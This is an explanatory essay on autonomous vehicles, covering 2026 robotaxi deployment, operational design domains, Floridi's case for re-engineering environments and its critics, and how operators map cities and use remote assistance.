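# Autonomous vehicles and their surroundings: must policy redesign the mobility system, or only regulate the vehicle?

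## What an autonomous vehicle needs from its surroundings

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose automated driving system does all the driving under stated conditions, with no human ready to take over. The most familiar kind in 2026 is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers and belongs to a managed fleet. Companies also run driverless minibuses, delivery vans, street sweepers and lorries. All of them use lane markings, traffic signals, kerbs and mobile networks that other people built, mostly for human drivers. Governments can regulate only the vehicle, or they can also change streets, charges and public transport to suit it. Researchers disagree about whether this much larger undertaking is necessary.

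### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, the human does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both, but the human must watch the road the whole time. A Level 3 system drives in limited conditions, such as on an expressway, and the human may look away but must take over on request. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety standard taking effect in July 2027 therefore requires Level 3 vehicles to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over, and must bring the vehicle to a safe stop itself if conditions go beyond what it can handle. A Level 5 system would drive without human help on any road and in any weather that a human driver could manage.

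Up to Level 2, the driver deals with bad roads. If a lane line fades and the assistance drops out, the driver steers and the trip continues. At Level 4, there is no driver to take over, so the driving system or the company's staff must handle the problem, or the car stops and delays the traffic behind it.

### The driving system and its limits

A Level 4 system does five jobs many times a second. It perceives the scene through cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and software turns their signals into objects with a position and a speed. It locates itself using satellite positioning, motion sensors and, in most robotaxis, a detailed stored map that it compares with what the sensors detect. It predicts where other road users may be over the next few seconds. It plans a path and a speed that keep clear of them and obey the traffic rules. It then steers,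 brakes or accelerates to follow that plan. Some newer systems use a single neural network for several of these jobs, so the jobs are not always separate in the software. An early mistake still affects what follows; for example, a vehicle that places itself one lane too far to the left may obey the wrong traffic light.

No existing system does all this everywhere. Engineers design each system for a particular set of roads, speeds, weather, hours and other conditions, called its operational design domain. Companies usually widen this domain in stages. When Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, its cars carried the public only on city streets. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), driverless testing was under way at the terminals of Love Field airport and would soon begin on the freeways, as the last step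 before passengers could ride there.

A domain can also shrink. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's weekly rides in California were about 24 percent higher in September than in July and August, as freeway access returned. Hubbard considers the summer dip consistent with the freeway pause, though a growing service area may also have helped the recovery.

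Jurisdictions differ in how strictly the law binds a company to its stated domain. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares ten American jurisdictions. California ties its authorisation to the certified domain. Pennsylvania lets the developer define the domain and asks for a new application when the domain expands. Texas defines no domain.

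An operational design domain describes the surroundings in which an autonomous vehicle is designed to operate. When the system cannot handle a condition, the company can improve the system, keep the vehicle away from that condition, or wait for someone to change the street.

### A junction in the rain

Suppose a robotaxi approaches a signal-controlled junction on a wet evening. It has to turn left across oncoming traffic and drop off its passenger a few metres past the junction.

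The vehicle itself must handle much of the difficulty of driving in rain. Drops on a lens blur the camera image and rain scatters laser pulses, so the car needs a way to clean its sensors. It also needs radar, which rain affects less, to supplement them, and software that allows for a longer braking distance on wet roads. The road authority is partly responsible for braking too, since the road surface and drains determine how much grip the tyres have.

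Wet lane markings are harder to see because the paint reflects headlight beams away from the car, and the lines can disappear from the camera image. A stored map can compensate, because it holds the position of each lane and records which signal governs the left turn. But if a road crew moved the lanes last week and nobody has updated the map, it introduces errors. The signal itself has to be visible and working. In a power cut it goes dark and drivers have to negotiate who goes first, which is much harder for software to handle than red and green lights.

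The vehicle makes its driving decisions on board and can finish the turn without a radio connection. The connection carries bookings, map updates and remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers a query from the vehicle or suggests a path while the vehicle remains in control of the driving. A vehicle that needs this help and cannot get it may wait where it is.

An autonomous vehicle needs a place to stop, which better sensors cannot provide. If the kerb is full, the car can stop in the traffic lane, drive round the block, or drop its passenger farther away to walk back. Whether any of these is necessary, and which are legal, depends on how the city has allocated kerb space.

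An autonomous vehicle also has to predict what other people on the road will do. A pedestrian with a hood up may run across against the signal, a cyclist may swing out around a puddle, or an oncoming driver may flash the headlights to give way. Prediction works because most people usually keep to their habits. They are also guessing what the robotaxi will do.

In *Highway Readiness Assessment for SAE Levels of Automation and V2X Notification*, Italiano, Marino and colleagues (2026) asked 17 professionals from universities, industry and road management about the relative importance of supports outside the vehicle. The respondents scored how strongly automation would be affected if each feature of a highway were missing or degraded, using 0 for minimal, 1 for moderate and 2 for strong. They scored each feature once for Levels 1 and 2 and once for Levels 3 and 4.

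| Group of road features | Average score, Levels 1–2 | Average score, Levels 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Markings and signs | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Maintenance and management | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Road design and safety features | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Preloaded high-definition maps | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Respondents rated every group of features as more important at the higher levels of automation, and detailed maps gained by far the most. Among single features, emergency lanes and dedicated lanes for automated vehicles also rose sharply. Respondents seem to have reasoned that a vehicle with no attentive driver needs somewhere to go when something fails. An operator can make its own maps, but it needs a road authority to provide an emergency lane.

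The researchers used these scores as weights in a readiness index for a 24-kilometre motorway corridor in northern Italy. Each 100-metre segment receives 0, 1 or 2 points for each feature. The index multiplies the points by the weights, adds them up, and expresses the total as a percentage of the highest possible total. A segment that scores 66 percent or more counts as highly likely to suit the given level of automation. In its actual condition, most of the corridor met this threshold for Level 4. When the researchers simulated roadworks with poor temporary markings and broken lane lines, several segments fell below it, and when they simulated neglect, some fell into the lowest class. These simulations only entered worse road values into the formula and involved no automated vehicles, so the results reflect expert opinion about the road, not measurements of how any car would perform on it.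 The study also covers only a motorway, and few robotaxis do most of their driving on motorways.

### Deployment in late 2026

Driver assistance is now common in private cars and has spread much faster than automated driving, though press coverage often conflates the two. In China, 70.5 percent of new passenger vehicles had Level 2 functions as of July 2026, Xinhua reported from ministry data, and 34.2 percent had Navigate on Autopilot, an advanced form of assistance that follows a route while the driver supervises. Level 3 automation is still on trial there. Thirty cars made by BAIC began running on designated Beijing expressways in January and had covered a little over 150,000 kilometres by mid-October.

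Driverless services operate on a scale of thousands of vehicles. The Chinese company WeRide works on both robotaxis and systems for assisted and Level 3 driving. According to its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), it had delivered more than 100,000 units of its system for assisted and Level 3 driving by the end of September. It had just over 2,300 robotaxis at the end of October.

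Waymo has the largest fleet in the United States. Citing the news outlet Semafor, Stumpf writes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the company had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly aims for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counts 14 cities with public service after Denver, San Diego and Tampa began admitting riders in September.

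Waymo's cars are unevenly spread across cities. The company does not publish the number in each city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg estimate of more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and a few dozen each in Denver and San Antonio. The service areas are also growing. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

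California publishes the best data because its Public Utilities Commission makes operators report their trips. From July to September 2026, Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the state and drove 33.3 million miles, including miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard. It gave 1,528,823 of those rides in September, or about 51,000 a day. Driverless taxis in California carried passengers for less than half a million miles a month until the middle of 2024, but for nearly five million miles in September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*.

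The Chinese figures are harder to compare. According to the quarterly results of the search company Baidu, reported by 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*, its Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October and driven about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, and more than 390 million in total. Waymo's California cars drove about 54 million kilometres in the same three months. The 30 cities are also at very different stages, which Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) classes as road testing, carrying passengers, fully driverless service and profit on each car. In Wuhan, long the showpiece, Baidu suspended commercial service after many cars stopped abnormally at the end of March 2026. In November it was running road tests in one district to prepare for a return in stages.

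Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, reported 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. It has joined two zones in Guangzhou into one service area of more than 1,000 square kilometres and also runs driverless cars in Shenzhen and Shanghai, according to Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide's largest Chinese operation is also in Guangzhou, but about 600 of its robotaxis operate in the Middle East, and more than 90% of its robotaxi revenue comes from abroad.

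Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide together have about 9,000 robotaxis. Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs Research figures that put the world's commercial fleet at roughly 7,000 in 2025 and projected about 1 million by 2030. That would require around hundredfold growth in four years, which may well not happen. But how streets cope with a few hundred robotaxis per city is weak evidence of how they would cope with tens of thousands, and policy made now has to allow for both fleet sizes.

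### Four layers on which policy can act

The first layer is the vehicle, including its hardware, its driving system and the tests that both must pass. In the United States, the federal government regulates this layer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets vehicle standards, manufacturers certify their own compliance, and the agency follows up with crash reports, defect investigations and recalls. Ahsan and colleagues point out that the standards do not explicitly cover fully driverless systems.

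The second layer is the fleet's operation, meaning where and when the vehicles run, how many there are, and what staff support them. American states control much of this, and their rules differ widely. Georgia and North Carolina require little beyond registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require reports after deployment and a plan for dealing with the police. Before a robotaxi company may carry passengers in California, it needs permits from two agencies, one for the technology and one for the commercial service.

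The third layer is the physical and digital road, which includes markings, signals, lane layout, maintenance, maps, mobile coverage and roadside sensors. Changes to this layer come closest to what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls enveloping, which means reshaping an environment around what a machine can do. China has pilot schemes in 20 cities to link vehicles, roadside equipment and city computing platforms. It has also opened more than 57,000 kilometres of road to testing, but this belongs under the operation of fleets because it only grants permission and may leave the road itself unchanged.

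The fourth layer is the demand for travel, which depends on prices, kerb space, public transport and land use. Although the kerb is physically part of the road, disputes over it concern who may use it and what they must pay. Even a robotaxi that never makes a mistake takes up street space and competes with buses on fares.

One fault can have remedies on every layer. To deal with a dark traffic signal, for example, engineers can improve the vehicle's software, a regulator can order the fleet to avoid districts without power, and the city can fit its signals with batteries or limit the number of cars that reach the junction. The costs of each remedy fall on different people, and only the first remedy changes nothing outside the vehicle. Which of the four layers must public policy change, and is the purpose to let autonomous vehicles work widely and safely, or to make sure that they do more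 good than harm once they work?

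## The argument for re-engineering whole environments

In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Floridi (2019) argued that public policy and business strategy should concentrate on re-engineering whole environments so that autonomous vehicles can become ordinary. The paper is a five-page editor's letter in *Philosophy & Technology*, and most of it concerns how digital technology changes travel. The call for re-engineering takes up one paragraph and part of the conclusion, and the abstract of a reprint (Floridi, 2021) does not mention it. The argument therefore needs some reconstruction before anyone can test it.

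### Journeys and trips

Floridi argues that digital technology does not simply reduce the need to travel. He divides travel into the journey and the trip. The journey is the physical movement between places, which has a distance, a duration and a cost. The trip is the traveller's experience, including comfort, novelty, enjoyment and how long it seems to take. Digital technology can remove or improve either component, which gives four combinations.

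| Combination | Journey | Trip | Floridi's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Remote work, online shopping |
| B | Hardly noticed | Yes | Cruises, entertainment on board, perhaps virtual holidays |
| C | Yes | No | Crewless ships, delivery drones, warehouse robots |
| D | Yes | Yes | Motorbikes, hired sports cars, shared bicycles |

A robotaxi fits two of these rows. Floridi lists increasingly autonomous cars under B because they relieve the traveller of the tedious parts of the journey. But a robotaxi driving empty to its next passenger fits row C, because nobody is aboard to experience anything.

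Floridi also argues that less travel by people is likely to require more travel by machines. When someone shops online instead of going out, a courier has to bring the goods, which gives companies a reason to automate delivery. He adds that enthusiasts who expect driverless cars to reduce mobility are mistaken, because people who cannot drive today will be able to travel by car as automation improves. He gives no figures for either effect, and a single delivery van may replace dozens of separate drives to the shops, so less human travel could also mean fewer vehicle miles overall.

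### From the possible to the feasible

Floridi expects automation in the near future in places such as dedicated public transport lanes, airports and warehouses. He warns against confusing what is logically possible with what is feasible. A Level 5 vehicle, which could drive anywhere without a human, is logically possible because the idea contains no contradiction, and engineers might one day solve every problem it raises. But he thinks people are more likely to transform whole environments so that existing technology can work in them.

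His example is the road sign. Engineers could try to build a visual system that recognises every sign in any weather, from a foggy country lane to a busy city on a rainy night. Or they could take one environment, such as an airport, and refit all its signs to communicate with vehicles by radio, so that the vehicles no longer need to see them.

Some engineers already thought along similar lines. In *The ethical apparatus*, Ganesh (2021) describes asking an automotive engineer in California in 2018 when the driverless car would be ready. He replied that she should ask where it would be ready, and suggested places with fixed paths and few surprises, such as the bus route between an airport terminal and a plane. Floridi prefers to ask how autonomous driving will arrive, and he uses a survey by the carmaker Audi to answer.

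In the survey, which covered nine countries in Europe, Asia and North America, 82 percent of respondents were interested in autonomous driving, but 70 percent worried about losing control and 65 percent about the lack of a legal framework. Only 28 percent were willing to pay more for an autonomous vehicle. Floridi explains the contrast by distinguishing a novelty, which people can appreciate for free, from a change, which brings risks and costs. Because people's needs and attitudes differ, he wants companies to offer a variety of options and degrees of automation.

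Floridi's conclusion combines variety with the enveloping of whole environments, but he does not discuss how these aims can conflict. Radio signs, for example, help only vehicles with a compatible receiver, so an authority that builds an environment around one technology puts other designs at a disadvantage.

The paper arose from work with Audi, which Floridi thanks for the opportunity to collaborate on its study. A carmaker benefits when someone else pays to make roads easier for its products, though this does not make his argument wrong. The survey results he cites cover people's attitudes to the vehicles, but not whether they would accept rebuilt streets or pay for them.

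### What enveloping means

In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, applied the idea to any environment that people fit around a machine's abilities. A small example is the dishwasher, a closed box in which spraying hot water is enough to clean the dishes, so the machine doesn't need to find a sink, pick up plates or look for grease. Floridi later wrote that a dishwasher can clean dishes as well as a person without cleaning them in the same way or needing any intelligence.

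A car factory is a larger example of an envelope. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) pointed out that manufacturers build an artificial environment around industrial robots rather than sending them out into the world to build cars. He had already written in 2011 that driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings increasingly suited machines of limited ability, though he offered no measurements of roads or vehicles to support this.

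*Enveloping the World* (Floridi, 2013) counts satellites, sensors, data and devices that communicate with one another as parts of the trend towards enveloping, so an envelope need not consist of walls or machinery. This matters for robotaxis because they depend heavily on stored street data.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Floridi describes enveloping as a way to turn difficult tasks, which demand skill, into complex ones, which demand a lot of computation. In a Syndicate symposium on the book, Massimo Durante discusses this using Floridi's comparison of chess with football. The rules of chess define every possible move, so a computer can generate games and learn from them. The rules of football only forbid certain actions and leave players otherwise free.

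Road traffic is more like football than chess. In many places the law forbids pedestrians to cross against a signal, but they can still do it. A radio sign would give the car an unambiguous message, which would make one part of driving more like chess. But predicting whether someone is about to step off the kerb would be as hard as before, unless the authority also put up a fence.

### Enveloping as a condition for regulation

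Floridi uses enveloping to explain when machines succeed. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, uses it to decide when they are acceptable. Robbins starts from the problem that people often cannot discover why a machine-learning system reached a particular decision. He argues that they can accept such a system if they know enough about everything around the decision:

- the data on which developers trained the system
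- the inputs it may receive
- its function
- its possible outputs
- the boundaries within which it works.

A program that sorts photographs of moles into malignant and benign can meet this condition even if nobody can explain its results. Robbins thinks a driverless car cannot meet it, because the car's inputs include almost anything that may happen on or near a road and its outputs can kill. A full envelope for driverless cars would exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Every sign and lane marking would emit a signal, and the cars could not leave the zone. Robbins concludes that introducing the cars is unethical if such an envelope is too difficult to build.

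This standard seems too strict for road vehicles. Governments license human drivers after a test of competence, even though they too can kill and will meet situations that nobody can list in advance. A regulator could judge a driving system by its crashes per mile without knowing every scene it might encounter. Part of Robbins's evidence also comes from Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires a human to watch the road.

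Even so, Robbins's list gives a regulator useful things to demand from a company. The boundaries, for example, correspond closely to the operational design domain. Robbins also admits that an envelope does not guarantee that a machine will perform well or change society for the better.

### The premises and how well they hold

Floridi's argument has roughly this form:

1. A vehicle that can drive everywhere in all conditions is logically possible, but engineers are unlikely to achieve it in practice.
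2. Machines with limited abilities succeed when people reshape the surroundings to suit them.
3. Re-engineering a particular environment is more feasible than building a vehicle that can cope with every environment.
4. Autonomous vehicles should become an ordinary part of life.
5. Public policy and business strategy should therefore concentrate on re-engineering whole environments.

Floridi gives reasons for the first three statements and takes the fourth for granted.

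Floridi's doubt about Level 5 has held up so far. Seven years later, no company runs a vehicle that can drive everywhere. But robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles, which only have to drive within a stated domain. Floridi compares a perfect vehicle with a rebuilt environment and leaves out a limited vehicle that works on ordinary streets its operator has chosen. Most current driverless services use vehicles of this kind.

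Dishwashers and factory robots show that enveloping can work, but a policy of concentrating on it would be justified only if almost nothing else worked, and these examples do not show that. Each machine also has a single owner, who pays for the envelope, decides who may enter it and gains from the result. A city street has many users with conflicting interests, and people who never ride in a robotaxi may have to help pay for the changes.

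The comparison behind the third premise is uneven because Floridi compares a visual system for all places and all weather with radio signs in one airport. Reading signs visually would also be easier in an airport, where the operator knows where every sign is and can keep it clean and well lit. A fair comparison would use the costs of both methods in the same place. Across a whole country, authorities would have to convert and maintain every sign, and a car that might encounter an unconverted one would still need a camera to read it. Signs are also a relatively easy part of driving because they don't move and a map can record them.

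Whether autonomous vehicles should become common depends on how they would affect safety, traffic, the environment and access to travel, and widespread interest alone doesn't show that they should.

Floridi's conclusion also goes further than his premises, because he predicts that people will transform environments and then recommends that governments concentrate on doing so. An airport may sensibly buy radio signs for its own buses while the city outside changes nothing. To justify public spending on streets, he would need to show that it would do more good than other uses of the money, such as better vehicles or more frequent buses.

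### The enabling claim and the outcome claim

People who call for a redesign of the surroundings may be making either of two claims. The enabling claim is that surroundings must be adapted before autonomous vehicles can work widely and safely. The outcome claim is that even autonomous vehicles that work cannot do more good than harm until the mobility system is redesigned, including public transport, prices, rules and travellers' habits as well as roads and signals.

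The two claims lead to different policies. People who accept the enabling claim will want machine-readable signs, better lane markings or roadside transmitters, while those who accept the outcome claim may want road charges, bus lanes or stricter rules for the kerb. Either claim could be true without the other. Autonomous vehicles might handle all existing streets perfectly but fill them with traffic. Or they might need expensive new roads but then bring large benefits without further intervention.

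Floridi argues for the enabling claim by contrasting visual recognition with radio signs to show what would make the vehicles work. His only comment on outcomes is a closing remark that the innovation will "hopefully" also make autonomous vehicles more environmentally sustainable than today's. He doesn't explain how re-engineered surroundings would do this. His account of travel even gives a reason to doubt it, because if more people travel by car and deliveries multiply, the extra miles may cancel the gain from cleaner vehicles.

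### Driverless cars on ordinary streets

The clearest objection to the enabling claim is that driverless cars already work in mixed traffic. Waymo's millions of rides in California have taken place on streets shared with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, with signs designed for people.

Iapaolo (2023) argued in *The system of autono-mobility* that cities would have to change socially and spatially before self-driving cars could spread through them. Iapaolo uses "autono-mobility" to mean the cars together with their infrastructure, maps, training data, laws and social habits. Automated vehicles already worked in ports, mines and airports, where little unexpected happens, but Iapaolo considered computer vision too unreliable for crowded city traffic, a judgement that is now out of date, at least in the cities where robotaxis operate.

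A defender of the enabling claim can reply that these cars do have an envelope, although it is less visible than a factory wall. They rely on detailed maps and on geofences, the digital boundaries of a service that keep them out of places they cannot handle. Iapaolo emphasizes both. Someone has to survey each street before the cars can use it and again when it changes, so the cars need considerable preparation even though people describe them as autonomous.

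This reply is right about how the cars work, but it greatly weakens the claim. Every Level 4 vehicle has a limited domain by definition, so if any map or boundary counts as an envelope, no Level 4 service could ever be evidence against the enabling claim. An operator can also make and pay for a map without the city changing the street or doing anything else. The relevant claim for policy is the narrower one that autonomous vehicles cannot spread widely and safely unless public authorities alter roads, signals or communications.

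This narrower claim would be false if driverless services spread to cities with worn lane markings, old signals and heavy snow, and kept a good safety record there without special public works. If expansion repeatedly stalled in such cities until the authorities improved the roads, that would support the claim. Growth in easy places is weaker evidence, because operators choose where to go. Waymo's fleet, for instance, remains concentrated in cities where snow is rare. The Californian rides show that large services can run without rebuilt streets, but not that they can do so everywhere.

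### People who have to adapt to machines

Even if enveloping works, the people who live inside the envelope may have to adapt too much. Floridi himself warned in 2011 that technologies might shape people's surroundings and "constrain us to adjust to them", because that can be the easiest or only way to make things work. He thought people might tolerate this when it matters little, or as a temporary solution while they wait for a better design.

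Full separation would require much more. In the complete envelope that Robbins describes, pedestrians and cyclists could no longer use the road. American cities set a precedent in the early twentieth century, when they restricted walking in the street to make room for cars. Robbins also expects that drivers who could not afford a driverless car might be left with crumbling roads as governments spent more on infrastructure for driverless cars.

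Iapaolo finds it paradoxical to simplify the world in order to make machines more autonomous. A car confined to its own lane behaves more predictably, like an airport shuttle, and has fewer decisions to make. Passengers may not mind, since most people want to reach their destination and care little how autonomous the car is, but pedestrians who lose a crossing have more reason to complain.

In the Syndicate symposium, Alessandro Blasimme takes up the question, from Floridi's 2023 book, of whether human wellbeing is the purpose of enveloping or humans are merely a means to it. Blasimme suspects that Floridi regards the process as more or less irreversible, which would leave people able only to adapt to it and soften its effects. Floridi replies that human freedom still has a role in shaping the future through better design, including "better enveloping", but he does not say how to tell better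 enveloping from worse.

Asking who else benefits from a change partly answers the objection. Fresh lane markings also help human drivers on a wet night, and a traffic signal with a backup battery helps everyone at the junction during a power cut. A fence that closes a crossing, however, helps the vehicle but hinders pedestrians. The objection is therefore weak against better maintenance but strong against segregated roads. Even if the street stays the same, people may have to adapt by learning how a robotaxi behaves at its junctions.

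### Who decides what the environment is for

The full title of Floridi's paper describes a shift from asking whether and when autonomous vehicles will arrive to asking where and how. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, want people to be able to ask "whether" again. They distinguish three kinds of human autonomy that driving automation affects: control over driving decisions, freedom to pursue a good life through mobility, and a say in transport policy. High automation may reduce a driver's control but give independence to someone who cannot drive because of age or disability. Since these effects can conflict, they think the trade-offs should be settled through political debate.

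Santoni de Sio and Fossa borrow an example from David Collingridge's 1980 work on the social control of technology, in which road planners asked citizens which route a new road should take but never whether they needed the road. They fear that something similar could happen with driving automation. They want the public to help decide which kind of automation to develop, for whom and for what purpose, and in some cases whether people need it at all, given the alternatives. Their reasons are partly practical, because engineers and officials do not know everything about how people travel, and partly political, because powerful companies can otherwise set the agenda.

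Iapaolo describes how this agenda can shift. Critics once asked whether the cars could drive safely in cities, but carmakers and consultants increasingly asked whether cities were ready for the cars. This framed inadequate roads, rather than inadequate vehicles, as the obstacle to progress. Maps also have political effects, because an operator that maps only profitable districts leaves the others without service.

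Responsibility for accidents may shift too. Ganesh points out that if autonomy depends on infrastructure, people could blame a crash on poor connectivity on that section of road or on weak testing rules. Sometimes this would be fair, but a company that persuades a city to provide special equipment may also be able to share the blame with the city.

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, give a more general reason to treat these choices as political. A driver in an emergency asks "what shall I do?", but a community regulating vehicles asks what "we" shall do, given its aims and available means. The paper treats each automated vehicle as one element in a transport system and leaves each community to rank aims such as safety, freedom and wellbeing. It also assumes that vehicles will be constantly connected and decide jointly, unlike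 a robotaxi that makes its driving decisions on board. The main point does not depend on that assumption, because a city must still decide how many such cars to admit and what they may do.

Floridi could accept most of this. A public that has considered the alternatives may vote to rebuild its streets for autonomous vehicles, and leaving them unchanged is also a political decision, since it too benefits some people more than others. But the objection does undermine the step from "this would make the vehicles work" to "policy should concentrate on it". That step needs an argument about outcomes, which the 2019 paper lacks.

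The outcome claim would look doubtful if a city admitted a large driverless fleet, left its prices, kerbs and public transport as they were, and several years later had fewer road deaths, no increase in traffic or pollution, and no worse access for people who never use the cars. It would gain support if such cities became more congested or lost bus services while similar cities that had introduced charges or protected their buses did not. Few cities have enough robotaxis yet to show either result. Even with good measurements, people may disagree about how many minutes of bus delay they would accept to prevent one serious injury.

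## How operators fit a service to a place without rebuilding the road

Robotaxi companies adapt to every city they enter, mostly by using their own data, staff and buildings. Their envelope, in Floridi's sense, consists mainly of a map, a boundary, a depot and a team that can help the cars remotely. How far such a private envelope can reach matters to the narrow enabling claim, because that claim concerns changes that only public authorities can make.

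### Opening a city

Waymo announced its Denver service in September 2025 and began carrying the public a year later. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Waymo had picked Denver, along with New York and Washington, as a cold-weather location. A 2017 Colorado law already let autonomous vehicles drive anywhere in the state if they obeyed the rules of the road, so Waymo drew the service boundary itself. It usually starts with about 50 square miles (130 square kilometres) around the city centre and expands as it gains confidence. Its Phoenix area had reached 350 square miles by August 2026, according to The Colorado Sun. Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026) put Denver's opening area at 60 square miles. That area excluded the airport, which Waymo would need a separate permit to serve.

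Once the company has chosen an area, staff drive the streets manually to map them. The cars then drive themselves with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Waymo planned to begin this stage in downtown Minneapolis and spread outwards, according to Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025). Later the specialist gets out, and employees ride as the first passengers. In Denver that stage lasted about two months.

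During testing, engineers compare the system's driving with a proven baseline and refine the software for local peculiarities. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes these peculiarities as "becoming fewer with every city", but gives no count. Waymo served the public in six cities in February 2026 and in 14 by September, which fits that description, but it may also have chosen cities similar to those it already knew.

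Operators usually open a service to the public gradually. In Dallas, Waymo began admitting people from an interest list in February 2026. It carried nearly 150,000 riders before it opened the service to everyone in August, 13 months after the announcement. In San Diego, Waymo also had to wait for a wider permit from California's Public Utilities Commission (SanDiegoVille, 2025).

The company also decides which roads and weather the service can handle. For Denver it brought a new vehicle, the Ojai, whose sensor housings clean themselves and are heated to prevent ice. Public officials can tighten these limits. When public safety requires it, California's regulator may restrict a fleet's size, its speed, or where and in what weather it operates, according to CDLLife. California's local officials can also send the operator a temporary geofence during a fire or at a crime scene, and its cars must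 leave or avoid the zone within two minutes, according to The Robot Report.

Meanwhile the operator prepares depots where staff clean, repair and charge the cars. Waymo was still working on its Denver depots two weeks before the launch. A depot needs a site and a large electricity supply, so planning officials and the power company can influence how quickly a fleet grows, even if nobody changes the streets.

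Emergency services have to learn to deal with a car that has no driver. Denver's fire department had arranged training with Waymo to reduce the risk of a robotaxi obstructing its crews. Waymo keeps field staff in every city where it operates, who can switch off the automated system and drive a stranded car away. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* requires companies to respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.

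### How a detailed map works

A high-definition map is a three-dimensional model of the street, usually accurate to within centimetres, with traffic rules attached. Waymo (2020) explained that staff make one by driving a car with sensors down each street while its lidar records the surroundings. Engineers remove pedestrians and other things that will have moved by the next visit. They then label what remains so that the software can recognise a particular line as the edge of the road, according to Popular Science's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos*. Waymo tests the map before sending it to the fleet.

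The finished map stores lane widths, kerb heights, speed limits and the positions of signals, stop signs and crossings. It also stores local rules. San Francisco, for example, has boarding areas where a car may not pass a stopped bus at more than 10 miles an hour, and Waymo marks each one. Some shops have roller shutters and dropped kerbs that look like driveways, so the map also needs to record where a vehicle could emerge.

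Satellite positioning alone cannot reliably place a car in the right lane. Between tall buildings the error can reach several metres, and a lane is only about 3.5 metres wide. The car therefore starts with a rough position from satellites and motion sensors. Its software works out where kerbs, poles and building fronts should appear from that position and compares them with what the lidar detects. It then looks for the shift and rotation that bring the two into the closest agreement. One common method minimises this sum:

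E(R, t) = Σᵢ ‖R pᵢ + t − mᵢ‖²

Here pᵢ is a point the lidar measured, mᵢ is the matching point on the map, R is the rotation and t is the shift. A one-degree error in the rotation misplaces an object 50 metres ahead by almost 90 centimetres. The car repeats the calculation as it moves because each estimate is soon out of date.

A map cannot show whether a traffic light is red. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, point out that cameras remain the main source for signals and signs, whose meaning depends on colour and fine detail. The map records where the car should look and helps it predict what others will do. For example, if the map shows a stop sign on a side street and a driver there is approaching too fast to stop, the robotaxi can slow down early.

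When a Waymo car's live sensor data don't match its map, the street may have changed. The car can then adjust its driving to what the sensors detect or take another route, and it reports the change to the operations centre and the rest of the fleet. Mapping staff check some of these reports before the other cars receive the update. Thousands of cars can benefit from the update, but the first car to arrive has to drive without it. This is harder when the old lane lines remain visible beside the new ones, because some of the sensor data still match the outdated map.

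Zhao and colleagues describe a shift in research from fixed maps to maps that vehicles build or update as they drive. They also find that current tests are weak at measuring whether a system correctly identifies how road features relate to one another or keeps its map consistent over time. A system can therefore score well at finding lane lines and still fail to identify which signal applies to which lane. Until tests cover these abilities, good scores won't show that a robotaxi can do without a stored map.

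### Remote assistance in normal operation

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff help automated vehicles. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared the work to that of dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. If nobody answers a driverless Aurora lorry, it should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

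Waymo gave the most detailed account in its reply to Markey. Its driving system sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the car could safely continue without it. Software assigns the request to an available worker with the right certificate. The worker may only need to check whether the cabin is clean or empty, or may suggest a path around an obstacle. The answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and in most cases the car has resolved the question by then. The car can reject or delay a suggestion, for instance because a cyclist is about to cross the path.

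Waymo's staff cannot steer or brake the car, but they have a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. It prompts the car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour with the wheels at a fixed angle. Waymo told Markey that it had used this tool only in training. Tesla's staff, by contrast, can take over a stopped or nearly stopped car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour after every other remedy has failed.

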